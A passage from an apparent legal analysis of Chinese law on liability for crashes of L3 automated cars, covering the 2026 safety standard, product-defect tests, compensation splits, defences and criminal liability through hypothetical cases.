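Private owners can't yet use L3 cars under the pilot, so this car belongs to an operator and the sleeping person is a safety officer. Under current law, the officer and the operator have to answer to the police for any violation. Because the system was steering, the police would probably call in the manufacturer too.

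The compulsory insurer pays its maximum of 200,000 yuan, which leaves 1 million. The car's side owes 750,000 of this, and the lorry's side bears the other 250,000. The operator's 5 million yuan of extra insurance covers the car's share, so the lorry driver should get his money without waiting for the companies to settle who was to blame.

Who ultimately pays depends on the records. The request came 18 seconds before the crash, so a video that covers only the last 15 seconds would miss it. The recorder's log should show when the request began, how it intensified, and whether the safety officer reacted. If the system gave proper warning, the officer was clearly at fault for sleeping. The operator, as the employer, would normally bear that cost, and under the Civil Code it could recover money from the officer only if the officer acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Falling asleep on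 duty might count as gross negligence.

But the unanswered request explains only why the system was still driving, not why the car hit the lorry. The system had to keep watching the road during the minimal-risk manoeuvre, and a stationary lorry in the slow lane is an obvious hazard. If the data shows that the radar detected the lorry but the software filtered it out as a road sign, the operator or its insurer has a strong claim against the maker. If spray hid the lorry until the last moment, the claim is weaker, though one could still ask why the car was going so fast. If a judge finds that the officer's sleep and a defect both contributed but can't separate their effects, Article 1172 could lead to an equal split of 375,000 yuan each.

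If the draft law passes in its present form, MIIT allows private L3 cars, and the sleeping person is the owner, the maker would have to accept the penalty for any violation because the system was active. The maker could argue that the owner should have woken up, but it would struggle to prove that the collision was unrelated to automated driving, because its own system was steering. The nine articles contain no duty to answer a takeover request, so it isn't clear that the police could penalise the owner for not answering one.

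The compensation is the same. The compulsory insurer pays 200,000 yuan, assuming the State Council keeps today's limit, and the car's side owes 750,000. The owner would probably have to pay this as the car's user, since neither Article 91 nor the special chapter names the maker instead. She may be worse protected than the pilot's operator, because the draft doesn't require 5 million yuan of extra cover. If her commercial policy covers only 500,000, she owes the remaining 250,000 herself. The lorry driver can also sue the maker for a defect, and the owner and her insurer can try to recover what they have paid.

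Who accepts the penalty could change if the noise wakes the owner a second before impact and she grabs the wheel and switches the system off. On a strict reading, the car would no longer be in automated mode when it hit the lorry, so Articles 97 and 98 might not apply. Yicai Global quotes an expert who expects later rules and court decisions to settle such cases. The police ministry could do so in its detailed measures, for example by attributing to the system any violation that began before the person took over. The timing matters less for the lorry driver's compensation, because Article 91 doesn't depend on whether the system was active, and one second would not be enough for the owner to prevent the crash.

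## Does meeting the standard protect a maker in court?

Meeting the 2026 standard will help a maker defend itself, but it probably won't defeat every claim. Chinese legal writers generally hold that a product can meet a national standard and still be defective, although some courts consider only whether it met the standard. No court has applied the 2026 standard yet, because it takes effect on 1 July 2027. But courts have already applied the law on defective products to machines as different as harvesters and electric cars.

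### What counts as a defect

Under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, a maker must compensate people harmed by a defect in its product. Liability is strict, so a maker can't escape it by showing that it was careful. The claimant must prove the defect, the loss and the causal link between them, according to the China chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), by the law firm King & Wood. A claimant can sue the seller instead, and the seller can then recover what it pays from the maker if the maker was responsible.

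The Civil Code doesn't define a defect, but Article 46 of the Product Quality Law does, in two tests. Under the danger test, a product is defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. Under the standards test, if a national or industry standard exists to protect health, people and property, a defect means failure to meet that standard.

This definition is in the current law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国产品质量法（2018修正）* (2018). SAMR published a complete revision for comment in October 2023, but the Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan doesn't include it, even among projects still in preparation.

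These rules apply only to products, and a recent ruling raised the question of whether software is one. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court published its decision that a generative AI service, which had given a user wrong information about applying to a college, was not a product. According to Chambers, the court reasoned that the service had no specific purpose, that testing it against quality standards was impractical, and that its output was not normally very dangerous. Those reasons don't apply to an automated driving system, which has one purpose, will have a mandatory standard and can kill people. The car is a product in any case, so the ruling could matter more to a company that supplies only the driving software and wants to argue that it provides a service.

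### A car that fails the standard

If a car fails the 2026 standard, the claimant can prove a defect without arguing about what is reasonable. Suppose the issued text keeps the June draft's 10-second minimum for the user to take over, and an L3 system gives only 7 seconds. The maker can't reply that 7 seconds is enough for most people. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *新型产品的缺陷认定研究*, a study of defects in new products, treat failure to meet a safety standard as an unreasonable danger in itself, so under their approach the failure alone would establish a defect.

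Xu and Zhang also complain that officials and judges sometimes find a defect when a product has broken only a rule about appearance. This is unlikely with a standard on safety requirements, but some of the standard's clauses concern the maker's organisation and documents. A maker that lets its hazard analysis go out of date may breach the standard even though the car is sound. The test under Article 46 is whether the product meets the standard, so a claimant would do better to find a fault in the car and use the poor records as evidence of how the fault arose.

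### Can a car that meets the standard be defective?

Lawyers disagree about whether a product that meets the standard can still be defective. On one reading, the danger test applies only if there is no standard. The law firm ADVANT Beiten explains the law this way in its *China Product Liability Law Q&A*. The wording of Article 46 supports this reading, since it defines a defect as failure to meet the standard where one exists. This reading also gives makers certainty, because the state has told them in advance what to build.

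On the other reading, a standard is only a minimum. Chambers calls compliance "only a bottom line" and reports that courts also ask whether the product is as safe as a reasonable person would expect. Xu and Zhang draw a similar conclusion from the "radish knife", a toy that became a craze among Chinese schoolchildren in 2023. Its packaging listed four parts of the mandatory toy-safety standard, but children still hurt themselves with it, and one pupil in Changsha needed four stitches in the eyebrow. Xu and Zhang argue that standards lag behind new products, so a toy can pass every existing test and still be dangerous in a way the drafters had not considered.

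*论民用航空产品责任中“缺陷”的认定标准* (2022), an article in a Beihang University journal, makes the same argument about aircraft. It accepts that airworthiness standards count as national standards under Article 46, but argues that they exist to help the state supervise aviation and should be only a minimum when a court decides whether an aircraft is defective.

Chen Wei (2022) argues in *作为规范的技术标准及其与法律的关系* that a mandatory standard binds when the state enforces public law, for example when MIIT refuses to approve a model, but doesn't bind a court in a private claim. Chen thinks courts should still follow the standard in most cases, because they lack the expertise and money to work out their own safety limits, but should use a better way of judging the facts if one exists in a particular case. Crashes of automated cars may often be such cases, since an expert can use the recorded data to reconstruct what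 the system detected and when it could have braked.

The decisions don't settle the dispute. The Beijing Lawyers Association's *律师办理产品质量责任纠纷案件业务操作指引* (2025) describes a case in which a man harvesting wheat on a slope died when his machine hit a stone, tipped over and threw him out. His family argued that the harvester should have had a seat belt. The Nanchong Intermediate Court found that the national standard didn't require one on this type of tracked machine, which was designed for fields sloping no more than 5 degrees, and found no defect.

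The case is only weak support for the view that compliance is enough, because the family also offered little evidence of a defect and did not ask for an expert examination at first instance. The guide concludes that a maker can avoid liability by proving both that its product meets the standard and that it has no safety hazard, which is more than compliance alone. The guide's lead editor, Yang Hongwei, was one of the maker's lawyers in the case.

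Two rulings on automatic emergency braking show how courts use the danger test when no safety standard applies. According to Chambers, a district court in Huaihua found an electric car defective because its braking system fell well short of the seller's marketing. The manual's disclaimer that the system only assisted the driver didn't protect the seller. The Taizhou Intermediate Court found no defect in a system that couldn't detect certain targets, because the manual clearly warned of this. Both rulings are in the People's Court Case Database as cases for reference, which guide other judges but don't bind them.

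A maker of L3 and L4 cars should be careful about relying on the Taizhou ruling. An L2 driver who reads in the manual that the brakes may miss a stopped lorry can watch for lorries, but an L3 user who is entitled to look away can't be expected to do so. Other road users, such as cyclists, won't have read the manual at all. The maker should exclude any situation the system can't handle from the design operating conditions and make sure that the system doesn't drive in it.

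The view that a standard is only a minimum has more support, but claimants can't count on it. Xu and Zhang report that officials and judges often follow the standard alone because "unreasonable danger" is so hard to define. The test they propose shows the difficulty. It scores a product on twelve criteria, each worth up to ten points, and treats it as defective if the total is more than 72. The radish knife scores 79, so an assessor who gave it one point less on seven criteria would find no defect.

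### How much does mandatory status add?

A claimant could already argue that a car is defective because it fails the 2024 recommended national standard, GB/T 44721-2024. Article 46 refers to national standards without saying that they must be mandatory. It also refers to industry standards, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes are now always recommended. If only mandatory standards counted, the reference to industry standards would have almost no effect today.

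The maker would answer that the legislature wrote the definition long before the present Standardization Law, when industry standards could still be mandatory. Xu and Zhang also read Article 46 as referring to mandatory standards. It would be odd if a product were defective by definition because its maker did not follow a standard it was free to ignore.

Even a claimant who won this argument would have trouble using the 2024 text, because it is hard to prove that a car lacked a "reasonable control strategy" without arguing about what is reasonable. The standards test is supposed to avoid that dispute. A buyer has a simpler claim if the maker declared that the car met the 2024 standard and it didn't, because the seller has then broken the contract. That claim doesn't help an injured pedestrian, who has no contract with the maker or seller.

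The standard becomes mandatory in July 2027, which removes the doubt about whether it counts, and its figures make a breach much easier to prove. However, under the transition reported from the June draft, makers of already approved models have until mid-2028 to comply, so one of these cars built in January 2028 could lawfully fall short of the standard. A court would probably have to use the danger test for such a car, but the claimant could cite the standard as evidence of what makers could achieve by then.

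### Defences for software that keeps changing

Article 41 of the Product Quality Law gives the maker three defences and requires it to prove the one it relies on. The first is that it did not put the product into circulation, for instance because a thief took a prototype from the test site. The second is that the defect arose later, for instance because a garage replaced a windscreen and left the camera behind it pointing the wrong way. The third is that science and technology at the time could not have revealed the defect.

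All three depend on the date the maker put the product into circulation. That date is clear for a kettle, but an automated car may receive new driving software every few months. Suppose a maker sells a car in August 2027, and an update in March 2028 makes it brake too late for cyclists. If only the date of sale counts, the defect did not exist when the car went into circulation, and the maker would escape strict liability for its own mistake. A court could avoid this by treating each update as a new product. The maker would then also have to show that the defect could not have been detected with the scientific knowledge of March 2028, rather than that of August 2027, so this defence would become harder with every update.

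The science defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a maker can't use it merely because its own engineers missed the problem. The three recommended test methods that support the 2026 standard will make the defence harder to use. If a simulation that followed the national method would have exposed the fault, the fault was evidently discoverable. More methods are being drafted. In November 2026 the automotive standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on testing "end-to-end" systems, in which a trained model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Comments are due by 10 December.

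The defence is harder to apply to trained models, because makers know that the models will misread some rare objects but can't list those objects in advance. A maker might say that nobody could have discovered this particular error. The claimant would reply that the general weakness was well known and that the maker sold the car anyway. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because otherwise the defence would cover almost every mistake such a model makes.

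The defence also loses its value once the maker learns of the problem. Article 1206 of the Civil Code requires a maker that discovers a defect after sale to act promptly, for example by warning users or recalling the product. A maker that acts too late or does too little is liable for the additional harm. If a car can receive a correction overnight, its maker will find it difficult to explain a delay of several months. Article 1207 adds punitive damages if someone dies or suffers serious harm to health because a maker knowingly went on selling a defective product or failed to take effective remedial measures. Wang and Gong (2021) argue in *我国缺陷产品惩罚性赔偿责任研究* that "knowingly" should cover only intentional conduct.

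### The driver benchmark and the safety dossier as evidence

The dispute over compliance may matter less for automated cars than for toys, because the 2026 standard itself contains a general safety requirement, the attentive-driver benchmark. If a car hits something that any attentive driver would have avoided, the claimant can argue that the car failed the standard even if it has a laboratory certificate, which would prove only that it passed the tests.

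The maker could reply that the benchmark concerns overall performance, since a system might miss one obstacle that a person would have seen and still crash far less often than an attentive driver. It could also argue that its car passed the inspections and tests the standard sets for deciding compliance. SAMR's rule that every clause of a mandatory standard must be verifiable supports this second argument. But if a judge accepted it, the benchmark would add very little to the individual tests. The danger test would also still apply if the judge regarded the standard as a minimum.

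The safety dossier can help either side. It shows which hazards the maker looked for and how it tested them, which is useful if the maker pleads that science could not have revealed the fault. It helps the maker much less against an ordinary claim, because careful work is no defence to strict liability. The claimant will search it for risks the maker decided to accept. If the maker accepted in the dossier that the system sometimes recognises dark objects late, and the car then hits a dark object, the maker can't say the risk was unknown. But accepting a risk is not the same as knowing about a defect, because every car carries some risk and only an unreasonable danger counts as a defect.

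Claimants first have to obtain the dossier. Chinese civil procedure has no general exchange of documents between the parties, but a party who can't obtain important evidence may ask the court to collect it. Chambers gives the example of an inspection report that a manufacturer holds. A claimant would have to use this general rule to get the dossier, because the Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 specifically covers crash records. The presumption against a party that withholds crash records without good reason would also apply to the dossier.

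According to Chambers, courts also tend to make the maker prove that a product isn't defective once the claimant has produced initial evidence that it may be and that it has caused harm. The maker then usually needs to show both that the product meets the relevant standards and that it poses no unreasonable danger. The Beijing guide notes that in a dispute over a car's automated driving function, the burden of proof can move from one side to the other as each presents its evidence.

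### When failing the standard is a crime

Article 146 of the Criminal Law covers anyone who makes a product that fails national or industry standards for protecting people and property, or who sells one knowing that it fails. It applies only if the breach caused serious consequences. Under prosecution guidelines from 2008, a death, a serious injury or a direct loss of 100,000 yuan is enough to open a case. The usual view is that the offence requires intent, so a maker that honestly believed its cars complied would not normally be guilty.

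The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more if the consequences are especially serious, and a fine of between half and twice the sales revenue. If a company sold 10,000 noncompliant cars at 200,000 yuan each, the fine would start at 1 billion yuan. Prosecutors can charge both the company and the people directly responsible.

Article 140 can apply even if nobody gets hurt. It covers passing off substandard products as ones that meet the requirements, once sales reach 50,000 yuan. A single new car usually costs more than that. A manager who knew the takeover time was too short and had the cars sold with conformity certificates would risk prosecution.

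Compliance protects a maker better against criminal charges than in a civil claim, because a maker can't be charged under Article 146 over a car that meets the standards. The driver benchmark leaves some uncertainty, but prosecutors would probably prefer a breach they can measure. Offences based on negligence, such as negligently causing a death, don't depend on any standard. *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* (2024), an article in Global Law Review, argues that makers and programmers may not be criminally negligent if they tried to avoid the possible dangers and the car failed in a way that nobody could foresee or that existing technology couldn't prevent. A thorough dossier would be good evidence of that effort.

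### A dinghy on the motorway

In a hypothetical crash on a clear afternoon in 2028, an L3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when a grey rubber dinghy that has fallen off a trailer is lying in its lane. The system detects an object 120 m ahead but misclassifies it as a wet patch until it is 45 m away. The car brakes at 5 m/s² and is still travelling at about 65 km/h when it hits the dinghy. It then spins into the next lane and injures a woman in another car. The model had passed every test in 2027, none of which involved a dinghy.

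The woman loses her claim against the maker if the court treats compliance as decisive and accepts the test results as proof of it. If the court also considers whether the car was dangerous, the records support her claim. An attentive driver could have seen the dinghy from 200 m away and would have had about seven seconds to respond. The car needed about 77 m to stop at that rate of braking, so even at 120 m the system had a second and a half before it had to brake.

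The maker could argue that science could not have revealed the fault, but that defence would probably fail, because objects falling off trailers are a long-familiar hazard and a simulation with a low grey object in the road might well have exposed the error. The woman's chances therefore depend largely on whether she can get the records and an expert to explain them. Without them, a judge may well rely on the test results, much as the court in Nanchong relied on the harvester standard.

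At night the benchmark could support the maker, because a driver using dipped headlights might see a dark dinghy only 50 or 60 m ahead and hit it too. The woman would then have to argue that people reasonably expect more from a car with radar.

The maker also has to deal with the fault once it learns of it. If it does nothing, and another of its cars hits a similar object six months later and kills someone, it can no longer argue that the fault was impossible to discover, and it would face a claim for punitive damages.

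### A monitor that checks too rarely

Under the 2026 standard, as Sun Hang described it, an L3 system must judge the user's condition at least every 30 seconds. A software error makes one model do so only every 50 seconds. While the system is driving one of these cars on an expressway, a lorry breaks through the central barrier and hits it, injuring a passenger. The user was awake, and the system had not issued a takeover request.

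The car is defective under the standards test, but the passenger's claim against the maker should still fail because one more check would have found the user awake and changed nothing. Chambers reports that courts often presume causation if a defect is very likely to have caused the injury, but here the maker can use the recorder's log to show that the defect didn't cause it. The passenger can still claim compensation from the lorry's side.

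The maker still has to correct the software. The Civil Code lets people endangered by a defect demand that the maker remove the danger before anyone gets hurt, and the authorities can order a recall and impose penalties. Article 146 of the Criminal Law wouldn't apply, because the breach didn't cause the injury. Article 140 might apply if managers knew about the error and kept selling the cars as compliant.

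The passenger would have a much better claim if the user had fallen asleep 40 seconds before a takeover request and failed to answer it, and the car had then hit the barrier by itself. A system that checked the user every 30 seconds would have done so at least once during the sleep before the request and could have sounded a warning, while one that checked every 50 seconds might have checked too late.
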